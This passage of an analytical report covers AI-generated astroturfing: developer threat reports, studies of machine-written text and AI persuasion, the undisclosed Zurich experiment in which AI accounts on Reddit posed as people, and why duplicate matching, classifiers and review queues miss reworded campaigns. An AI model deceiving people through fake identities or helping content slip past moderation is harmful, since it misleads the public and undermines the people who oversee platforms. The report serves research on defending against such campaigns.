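These cases are a selective sample of astroturfing. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and a developer can only catch people who use its own models. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computer leaves no prompts for a company to inspect. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. It said the user was part of a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" that emphasised running Chinese open-weight models locally.

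A developer that catches an operation may see only part of it in its own records, because the operator may also use other companies' models. The Bangladeshi operator probably took Claude's image descriptions to another company's model, since Claude couldn't make pictures. Lautman describes invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence organisation with possible links to Dark Clark, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

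The bias also affects how successful the campaigns appear. Careless operators are easier to catch, and a developer may ban a network before it finds an audience, as Anthropic did with GTG-54002, which would make campaigns that use AI look weaker than they are. But companies have reason to write about elaborate or alarming cases, and operators exaggerate their results to please whoever pays them, which would make the campaigns look stronger. The reports are good evidence of how people use the models, but they can't show how common the practice is or how often it works.

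### How much text do machines write?

Researchers estimate how common machine-written text is by running a detector on a large sample of text. The results vary greatly with the kind of text.

The security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied spam and malicious email sent between February 2022 and April 2025. In *Half the Spam in Your Inbox Is Generated by AI* (2025), Barracuda reported that AI wrote 51% of the spam by the end of that period, but only 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, a type of fraud in which the sender typically poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment.

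The researchers trained their own detectors and assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They counted anything the detectors flagged from before that date as a false positive, which gave them a baseline error rate for judging later results. They found that the AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly describes scam networks that used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously the work of non-native speakers.

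**Web articles.** *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, estimates that the AI-generated share of English-language web articles had levelled off at around 50% by May 2025. Graphite sampled 65,000 articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted an article as AI-generated if a detector made by the software company Surfer classified more than half of it as machine-written.

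Graphite estimated that the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of those written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. If p is the true share of AI articles, the share that the detector flags should be

0.994p + 0.042(1 − p).

Setting this equal to 0.50 gives p ≈ 0.48, so the detector's known errors barely change the result. A larger uncertainty is whether the detector works equally well on text from other models and on articles that a person has edited.

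The choice of websites matters far more. *AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) examined 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Using Pangram, a commercial detector, it found that AI had written about 9% of the articles wholly or in part. Two of the paper's authors founded the company that sells Pangram. Newspapers employ reporters, whereas Graphite's sample also included pages that exist mainly to attract search traffic, so both estimates can be right.

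**Social posts.** In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran a detector that they had built, OSM-Det, on about 2.4 million posts from three sites. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it attributed to AI rose as follows:

| Site | January 2022 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% |

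ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so most of the posts flagged then were probably false positives. If the false positive rate was the same in 2024, false positives would account for about half of Reddit's 2.45% but very little of the figures for Medium and Quora. People can easily generate Medium essays and Quora answers with a chatbot. Many Reddit posts are short replies in a conversation, so writers have less reason to use a model and the detector has less text to analyze.

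Macko and colleagues, in *Beyond Speculation* (2025), ran machine-text detectors on collections of real-world disinformation in several languages and found that the machine-written share increased after ChatGPT's release, with differences between languages and platforms. These collections contain mostly what fact-checkers and researchers have noticed, so they have their own selection bias.

All of these samples end by the summer of 2025, before the current generation of models. Their counts of machine-written text also include text that doesn't deceive anyone.

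## Does machine-written text change minds, and does a campaign need it to?

Counting machine-written text doesn't show whether it influences anyone. Suppose an operator wants a city to cancel a planned cycle lane. One well-argued post might persuade a resident who reads it, but five hundred posts from invented residents might convince the council that most people oppose the lane, even if none of the posts would change a reader's mind. With enough posts, the council might also never see what real residents wrote.

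A campaign can work by persuading people, by creating a false impression of agreement, or by crowding out other voices. Persuasion is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after they read a message.

### Persuading one reader

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using the models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a text and rated the policy again. Some read a message from a model and others read one by an ordinary person. A control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. Compared with the control group, support rose by the following number of points:

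| Policy | Model's message | Person's message |
|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or automatic voter registration | 3.15 | Not tested |

The differences between the models and the people were small enough to be due to chance. In the assault weapons experiment, about 94% of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it, almost the same as for the human messages. An astroturfer who would otherwise pay people to write comments loses little persuasiveness by using even these old models, but each reader's views move by only a few points.

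Conversations with newer models have larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further in conversation than with a single 200-word message, which puts the effect of the message alone at about 7 points. This is more than Bai and colleagues found, but the studies covered different countries and policies, so better models may not be the only reason. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

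Other researchers have found less benefit from conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring also made little difference in the British results, where giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points. A mass campaign can therefore use the same arguments on everyone.

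Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence helped much more. It raised the average shift to 10.60 points, from 8.34 when the model was just told to be persuasive. But only 62% of the claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made under this instruction were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, though, because telling another model to make things up produced more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

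Hackenburg and colleagues also trained software to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who did the same wouldn't need access to a leading company's model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders who could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants discussed British policies in text chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person.

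| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Comments under news stories are short, and their authors rarely get to exchange several messages with each reader, so this advantage doesn't apply to most astroturfing.

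Most of the effect had also worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Unlike the main experiments, this follow-up wasn't preregistered, meaning the researchers hadn't filed a public plan for it beforehand.

A separate test measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later.

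### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

All of these participants had agreed to take part in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test persuasion on people who didn't know they were in one. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI accounts there without telling anyone. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system that generated 16 candidate replies to each post, used a model to choose between them in a knockout tournament and posted the winner. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions:

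- The generic version saw only the post.
- The personalised version also received the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their Reddit history.
- The "community aligned" version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18.0% of the time, the generic ones 16.8% and the community-aligned ones 9.0%. People's direct replies to posts earned them 2.7% of the time.

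That is a large gap, but the comparison with people wasn't randomised. Reddit's users chose which posts to answer, and some presumably replied hastily, whereas every AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates. The researchers also compared the system with frequent commenters with a strong record of earning deltas, and the personalised version beat about 98% of them. This makes low effort a less likely explanation, but those commenters had also chosen which posts to answer.

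Deleted posts may also have biased the results. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out any that had since been deleted. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. A delta also records that someone publicly acknowledged a change of mind that day, but the change may have been small or brief.

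The accounts also used false identities. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, released by the forum's moderators, and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity. A reply might have worked because of its argument, or because the person it answered believed it came from a trauma counsellor. The released comments don't show which version of the system wrote them, so other researchers can't use them to check the reported rates.

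The experiment gives better evidence that AI accounts can pass as people. According to the Zurich researchers, nobody on the forum suggested in those four months that AI had written the accounts' comments. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community in April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation. One account had posed as a rape victim, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one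 of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule and that they had checked every comment for harm. They also called the setting ethical because the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views. But those users had asked for arguments from other people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which didn't require deceiving anyone.

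The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's top lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university says the researchers chose on their own not to publish and that its ethics committee intends to review such projects more strictly, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

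### Making a view look popular

A campaign can create a false impression of agreement without writing persuasive messages. Suppose 20 people in an online discussion support the cycle lane and 20 oppose it. If an operator adds 20 invented opponents, two-thirds of the participants will appear to oppose the lane. But the new comments have to look as if 20 different people wrote them.

Language models can write posts that pass as human. Most readers in Bai and colleagues' study thought people had written the models' messages, and the Zurich accounts went unnoticed on a forum full of practised debaters. These findings don't show whether readers then conclude that most people agree. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate write in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) that the sheer volume of posts encourages people to perceive a consensus, and cite work on AI-paraphrased messages by Dash and colleagues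 (2025). False consensus is also a central concern of researchers who warn about "AI swarms", groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate to imitate a community.

People can believe that others hold a view without adopting it themselves. A resident who decides that the cycle lane is unpopular may still want it but no longer think it worth defending at a council meeting. An experiment that measured only the resident's opinion of the lane would miss that effect.

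OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a campaign about a court case in Argentina, with instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions or other responses. OpenAI thought the campaign was designed to appear to attract engagement rather than to actually attract it. Posts with so few responses probably persuaded hardly anyone, and they can't have given the public much of a false impression of consensus either.

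### Crowding out other voices

Crowding out works because people have limited attention. If an operator adds 300 fake comments to 100 genuine ones, someone who reads 10 at random will see an average of 2.5 genuine comments instead of 10. But most large sites rank comments instead of showing them at random, and a comment ranked too low to be seen takes up no attention. For the same reason, an estimate that AI writes half of new web articles doesn't mean that AI writes half of what people read.

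An operator can also try to silence people directly. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister also had it edit reports on other operations. These reports described posting in bulk and abusing platforms' complaint systems to report dissidents' accounts. If a platform acts on such complaints, the operator can get a critic's account removed without having to outnumber or out-argue anyone.

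People may also leave on their own, which was the risk Gilbert saw for r/changemyview. If members suspect they are debating software, some may stop posting, even if very few accounts are fake.

Volume could plausibly do harm in these ways, but that doesn't establish how much harm it does. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, treats the significance of mass-produced AI content as an open question and proposes a research agenda to assess it.

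### The "Fish Food" tweets

A campaign needs people to see its messages, whichever route it takes. OpenAI's February report contains an unusually direct comparison of the reach of similar messages. The comparison concerns "Fish Food", OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose name means "fisherman". Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

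The accounts were used to write material for Rybar's own channels. The main user also generated batches of English comments that appeared on accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In one batch, four Telegram accounts each posted a different comment. The second comment quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third, so comments from the same source looked like replies to one another.

On another occasion, the user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, and reported these figures for the two extremes:

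| | Most-seen tweet | Least-seen tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | More than 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers on 26 January 2026 | More than 600,000 | 827 |

OpenAI concluded that the difference in views was more likely to come from the accounts' follower counts than from the use of AI. AI authorship can't explain the difference, because all six tweets came from the same model and prompt, and one still got more than 2,600 times as many views as another.

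It doesn't prove that follower counts were the cause. OpenAI gives them only for the accounts with the most and fewest views, so readers can't check whether the other four fit the pattern. The larger of those two accounts had about 725 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views, so followers don't explain the whole difference. Wording, timing or inactive followers could account for the rest. Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, either. OpenAI couldn't establish how the texts reached the accounts, and an operator might have given the best one to the account with the largest following.

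The comparison also includes no human-written tweets, so we can't tell whether people would have written more popular ones. View counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, either. In a stronger test, the same accounts would post human and AI messages in random order, and researchers would then survey the people who saw them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its product wasn't the decisive factor, although the view counts came from X.

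Rybar's business plans fit OpenAI's conclusion. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for potential clients. These included running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of amplifiers. A proposal for what seemed to be an election interference team, apparently in Africa, involved recruiting local agents and organising large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. Much of that money would have gone on reaching people, which a language model can't do without accounts, publishers or staff. OpenAI found no sign in Africa that these plans had gone ahead.

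### If readers are scarce, does cheap text matter?

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by the average change per person. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

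If all 57 views of the least-seen Fish Food tweet came from different people, and each of them shifted by 12.9 points, as participants did after a long conversation with a leading model, the total shift would be about 735 points. The most-seen tweet could match that by moving its 150,000 viewers by an average of 0.005 points.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, add that most people pay little attention to political news and will probably continue to. They expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it transforms them, and think lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They do expect AI to help less capable operators, who can now produce material they couldn't before. This would increase the number of campaigns without necessarily making any of them more effective.

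Small effects could still add up to enough votes to decide a close election. Campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold conversations with the people who answer. This lets them reach voters without building a following on social media. But the total effect depends on how long the individual effects last, and in the 2026 experiments the models' effect had shrunk by about 85% when the researchers checked months later. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect. They also doubt that many people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes in such a conversation. Rival campaigns can also use the same models, so some of their effects may cancel out.

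Scarce attention is less of an obstacle to faking consensus, because the audience that matters can be very small. The Chinese user's plan for the campaign in Japan included sending complaints to politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. Those emails would not have needed a large following, because a politician's staff read messages from strangers as part of their job. A campaign also doesn't always have to persuade the recipient. The FCC was already planning to repeal the net neutrality rules when the broadband industry paid for millions of comments in favour of repeal, and the comments could provide cover for that decision without changing anyone's mind.

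## Which moderation checks fail when every message is worded differently?

A council's staff may read every comment they receive, but the site's filters screen a campaign's comments first. A language model can give each comment its own wording at almost no cost, which affects duplicate matching, classifiers and human review differently.

### How duplicate matching works

The simplest kind of duplicate matching compares hashes, which are short codes calculated from each message's exact characters. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how well language models analyse public comments, hashed the first 500 characters of each comment, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This matched 475 of 1,260 comments to nine campaign letters. But changing one letter in those 500 characters produces a different hash, so the method only catches comments that keep the letter's opening wording.

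Software catches near-copies by comparing overlapping sequences of words. The sentence "The new cycle lane will hurt local shops on the high street" has 12 words and therefore 10 three-word sequences, such as "the new cycle" and "new cycle lane". Replacing "hurt" with "damage" changes the three sequences that contain that word and leaves the other seven unchanged.

The Jaccard similarity of two messages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together:

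J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity here is 7/13, or 0.54. Swapping one word lowers the similarity less in a longer message. Two 100-word comments that differ by four well-spaced words have a similarity of 86/110, or 0.78.

Large sites can't compare every pair of messages this way. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets, calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days at a million comparisons a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year. A method called MinHash avoids most of those comparisons:

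1. A hash function gives every word sequence an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each message.
2. The software repeats this with 100 different hash functions, so that 100 numbers represent each message.
3. It divides the 100 numbers into *b* bands of *r* numbers each, such as 20 bands of five. Two messages become a candidate pair if all the numbers in at least one band are the same.
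4. It compares the candidate pairs in full and discards those that aren't similar enough.

The first step works because the smallest number in the two messages combined is equally likely to come from any of their sequences. Both messages keep that number only if they share the sequence it came from, and the probability of this is J. All the numbers in one band therefore match with probability J^r. The chance that no band matches is (1 − J^r)^b, so the chance that the software picks out the pair is

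1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

With 20 bands of five, this gives:

| Similarity (J) | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

Similarity checks almost always catch a lightly reworded copy with a similarity of 0.8, but they almost always miss a rewording that shares only a fifth of its sequences with the original.

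Heavy spinning could already defeat this kind of matching. If a spammer changes every fourth word, the minimum that The Best Spinner's manual advised, only a quarter of the three-word sequences stay the same, and the similarity to the original falls to about 0.14. Zhang and colleagues could still identify spun articles because they had the tool's dictionary, but a language model's rewordings don't come from a fixed list of synonyms.

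A site could make the matching more sensitive by using 50 bands of two numbers, which would pick out 87% of pairs with a similarity of 0.2. It would also pick out about 40% of pairs with a similarity of 0.1, and the site would have to compare every selected pair in full. That comparison would do little to identify machine-generated messages, because residents who oppose a cycle lane for the same reasons will also use some of the same phrases.

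Large campaigns produce some candidate matches by chance even at the original setting. A thousand rewordings form 499,500 pairs, and if each pair had a similarity of 0.2, about 3,200 would become candidates. But the software would then compare those pairs in full and discard them for being only 20% similar.

### Matching words and matching meaning

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used MinHash on 10.79 million comments from Regulations.gov, the US government's main site for public comments on proposed rules. It worked well on form letters. The largest group contained 98,422 near-identical comments about a 2017 review of national monuments, and the 424 groups with at least 1,000 comments made up a fifth of the total.

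About 7.8 million comments, or 73%, matched no other comment. Spangher and colleagues warn that their figures overstate the number of distinct comments and understate the size of campaigns, because MinHash counts messages as unrelated when campaign software reorders their sentences or swaps in synonyms. They also didn't try to identify comments written by language models.

Software can compare meaning instead of wording, as Kao did with the net neutrality comments. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested this by adding made-up campaigns to real messages from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app. The real messages dated from June and July 2025, and many were about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had five to 20 invented channels, for which a language model wrote both ordinary-looking posts and posts promoting a fictional story.

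Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the software compared | Type of campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 |
| Identical text | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Words and word pairs | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 |
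| Words and word pairs | Reworded posts without distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 |
| Meaning | One campaign post per channel a day, without distinctive names | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing messages by meaning worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The scores for quieter campaigns also look good, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. The others were real channels that resembled one another more closely than the campaign's channels did, such as news aggregators that relayed the same sources.

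Lowering the threshold enough to find 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign would also have flagged 16.6% of the real channels. These included about 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, a platform that used this method could penalise some political communities much more than others.

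The software in the test could also analyze two weeks of repeated posts from each invented channel. In a comment section, an operator can use each account only once, which leaves the software one comment per account to analyze.

Comparing messages by meaning may become less useful if more honest users write with language models. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where a model also wrote the ordinary posts, and the score for a reworded campaign fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which probably explains some of the drop.

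### Why classifiers pass polite comments

Suppose a comment on the council's website says, "I run a small shop on this street and I'm worried that the cycle lane will make deliveries harder." It is polite and on topic, and a real shopkeeper could have written it. It contains nothing that a classifier scoring one comment at a time should flag. If an operator posts 500 comments like this under invented names, the classifier is no more likely to flag the last than the first.

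If an honest shopkeeper and someone running a fake comment campaign submit the same sentence, a classifier that scores only the text must give both the same score, however well it is trained, so any threshold that blocks the fake comment also blocks the shopkeeper's. The deception is in the number of comments and the false claim that different people wrote them, and neither appears in any single comment. A detector for machine-generated text wouldn't reliably identify the fake either, since the shopkeeper may have used a chatbot.

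Classifiers work better when a message breaks a rule by itself, for example by making a threat or linking to a known scam. Even then, spammers can sometimes write text that a classifier misjudges.

People also find it hard to judge posts in isolation. In the Bluesky audit by Singh and colleagues, annotators saw each post without the surrounding conversation. They agreed with Bluesky's labels on 90.9% of posts that started a conversation but only 71.5% of replies. Many of the replies carried labels for rudeness or intolerance, which often depend on what the other person said. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the annotators' lack of context rather than mistakes by Bluesky.

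### When the review queue overflows

Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts a day and its filters send 5% of them to human reviewers. That makes 500 reviews a day, and the reviewers can handle 1,000. If an operator then adds 40,000 posts a day and the filters flag them at the same rate, the reviewers receive 2,500 posts a day and fall behind by 1,500. After a week, the backlog is 10,500 posts, which would take more than ten days to clear even if no new ones arrived.

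Four-fifths of the flagged posts now come from the operator. If reviewers pick posts at random, they spend most of their time on the campaign and review only 200 of the 500 flagged posts from genuine users on the day those posts arrive.

The queue would be much shorter if the operator's posts were as polite as the shopkeeper's. At a flag rate of 1%, the 40,000 extra posts would add only 400 reviews, for a total of 900, and the staff could keep up. But the other 39,600 fake posts would be published without review. A short queue can therefore mean that a campaign is getting past the filters.

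Bluesky's moderators face a similar limit. Of the 27 harmful posts that Singh and colleagues found in their random sample, 17 were of kinds that Bluesky's staff label by hand, such as rude posts and threats, but none of those 17 had a label. They explain that moderators usually review only posts that someone reports or otherwise brings to their attention. The sample is small, but it suggests that human review covers very little of what people post.

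### Who pays for a shorter queue?

A site with 2,500 flagged posts and time to review 1,000 could hire more reviewers, but an operator can add posts much faster than the site can recruit and train staff. Options cheaper than hiring shift the burden onto users.

One way to shorten the review queue is to raise the threshold at which the filters flag a post. To get back to 1,000 reviews, the site would have to cut its flag rate from 5% to 2% and leave the other 1,500 posts up without reading them. If some of those posts contain threats or insults, leaving them up harms the people they target.

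Another response is to stop accepting new reports, appeals or submissions until the staff catch up. This hurts people with a genuine complaint, including anyone whose post the filter removed by mistake. A long delay can have much the same effect. When Bluesky reversed a spam label, it typically did so about a month and a half after the post appeared, when few people would still have been reading the conversation.

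Sites can also restrict newcomers. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 genuine posts each day come from accounts less than a month old, and all of the operator's accounts are new. Holding back every post from a new account would stop all 40,000 fake posts a day and delay 1,000 genuine ones. After a month, the operator's accounts would be old enough to post freely, but each new group of genuine users would still have to wait. The site would also lose any newcomers who gave up waiting.

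The policy Reddit announced in March 2026 is narrower, because it asks only accounts that seem automated to prove a human runs them. Most newcomers never have to do this, so the policy burdens honest users less than a waiting period for everyone would. One sign Reddit looks for is unusual speed, but that is a poor way to detect a campaign that spreads its posts across many accounts, each posting at a normal human pace.

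### Language models as moderators

Platforms can use language models too. A model can apply a written policy to every post, including the many that human moderators never see.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on 4,000 Bluesky posts that they had labelled themselves. They gave each model Bluesky's definitions of harmful content, the principles behind its rules and detailed instructions for applying them. These were the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts:

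| Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models found about five times as many harmful posts as Bluesky did, but they also flagged innocent ones, which Bluesky's system didn't do in this sample. Even with Gemini, the most precise model, 45% of the flagged posts were innocent. Only about 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so a few different decisions would noticeably change these scores. That may also be why Bluesky's recall is lower here than the 0.222 in the audit.

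The comparison is also a little unfair to Bluesky. Its automated labels for harmful content mostly cover images, and its staff deal with abusive text largely when someone reports it. The models were given every post, so some of their advantage comes from posts that nobody at Bluesky had looked at.

When the models had only short definitions of each kind of harm, they flagged far too many posts. Adding the rest of the policy roughly halved the number they flagged. Showing them examples of past decisions worked about as well for the best models but took much longer and cost more. Llama Guard, which Meta built to detect unsafe content, did worse than the general-purpose model it was based on, with an F1 score of 0.14 compared with 0.44.

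Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, ran a similar test on 3,306 text-only posts, using smaller open-weight models. They asked each model whether a post was rude, intolerant or threatening. The scores varied by model and type of harm:

| | Open-weight models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts correctly flagged | 81–97% | 72–98% |
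| Innocent posts correctly passed | 91–100% | 93–99% |

Each of the open-weight models could run on a single consumer graphics card, so even a volunteer-run forum could use one without sending members' posts to an outside company. The researchers left out a few dozen posts on which these models failed to finish their answers, which may have slightly improved the models' measured results. They also counted a post as flagged if a proprietary model's provider blocked it with a content filter.

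Much of the gap between these figures and the first study's much lower precision scores comes from the mix of posts. Chou and colleagues deliberately included many harmful posts, which are rare in normal traffic. Suppose a model catches 90% of harmful posts and correctly passes 95% of innocent ones. If 27 of every 1,000 posts are harmful, it will flag about 24 of them and 49 innocent posts. Two-thirds of its flags will be wrong, so a site that automatically removed flagged posts would punish more innocent users than guilty ones.

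Some of these errors are disagreements about the rules. The human moderators in the second study agreed with one another on 83% to 92% of posts when judging rudeness, and the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91%.

### What automated review costs

Majumdar and colleagues paid $26 to $49 to run Gemini on their 4,000 posts and $17 to $63 to run GPT-5.6, depending on how much of the policy they included. At the highest Gemini price, about 1.2 cents per post, checking all 50,000 posts on the flooded site would cost about $610 a day. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. Checking all of them at the same price would cost roughly $46,000 a day.

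A platform can save money by running an open-weight model itself. With the full policy, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute, or about 70,000 a day. One copy could keep up with the flooded site, but Bluesky would need more than 50 copies. The researchers didn't test the models on a live stream of posts, where traffic can rise suddenly.

Cheap models help operators as well as platforms. The operator pays only to write the 40,000 fake posts, but the platform has to check those and the 10,000 genuine ones. The platform also has to give the model a policy with each check, and Bluesky's is about 3,000 words, far longer than a typical comment.

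Using the model only on the 2,500 posts that the filters had already flagged would be cheaper, at about $31 a day at the Gemini price. The model would probably also be more precise, because more of those posts would be harmful. Majumdar and colleagues tested something similar on 1,000 posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already labelled. People judged 34.6% of them harmful, and Gemini found 87% of those with a precision of 0.80. Used this way, a model could clear many of the filters' obvious mistakes and leave staff more time for difficult cases.

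It wouldn't help with the shopkeeper's comment, which the filters would never have flagged. Both studies used models to assess one post at a time, and neither tested them on astroturfing. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that detecting spam requires information about activity across the platform. A model might detect something odd if it were given all 500 cycle-lane comments together, but the site would first have to work out which comments to group, perhaps from when and where the accounts posted them. The site would also need to distinguish invented residents from real ones who happened to agree.

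## How do ratings, reputation scores and public consultations break?

Fake identities do the most damage in systems that count people's responses. Shopping sites average stars, forums add up votes, and councils publish the percentage of respondents who supported a plan. They all assume that each account or form represents a different person. In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many false identities, which makes that assumption false. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with anything, because each fake account votes in the ordinary way and the software adds up the votes correctly.

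If 60 residents support a cycle lane and 40 oppose it, an operator needs 21 fake opponents to produce a majority against it. The number needed is always one more than the genuine majority's lead, so the closer the split, the fewer fake participants it takes to reverse the result.

### Thirty fake ratings

A reputation system condenses past ratings into a score that tells strangers how far to trust a seller. A well-known version, the beta reputation score, is

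(r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

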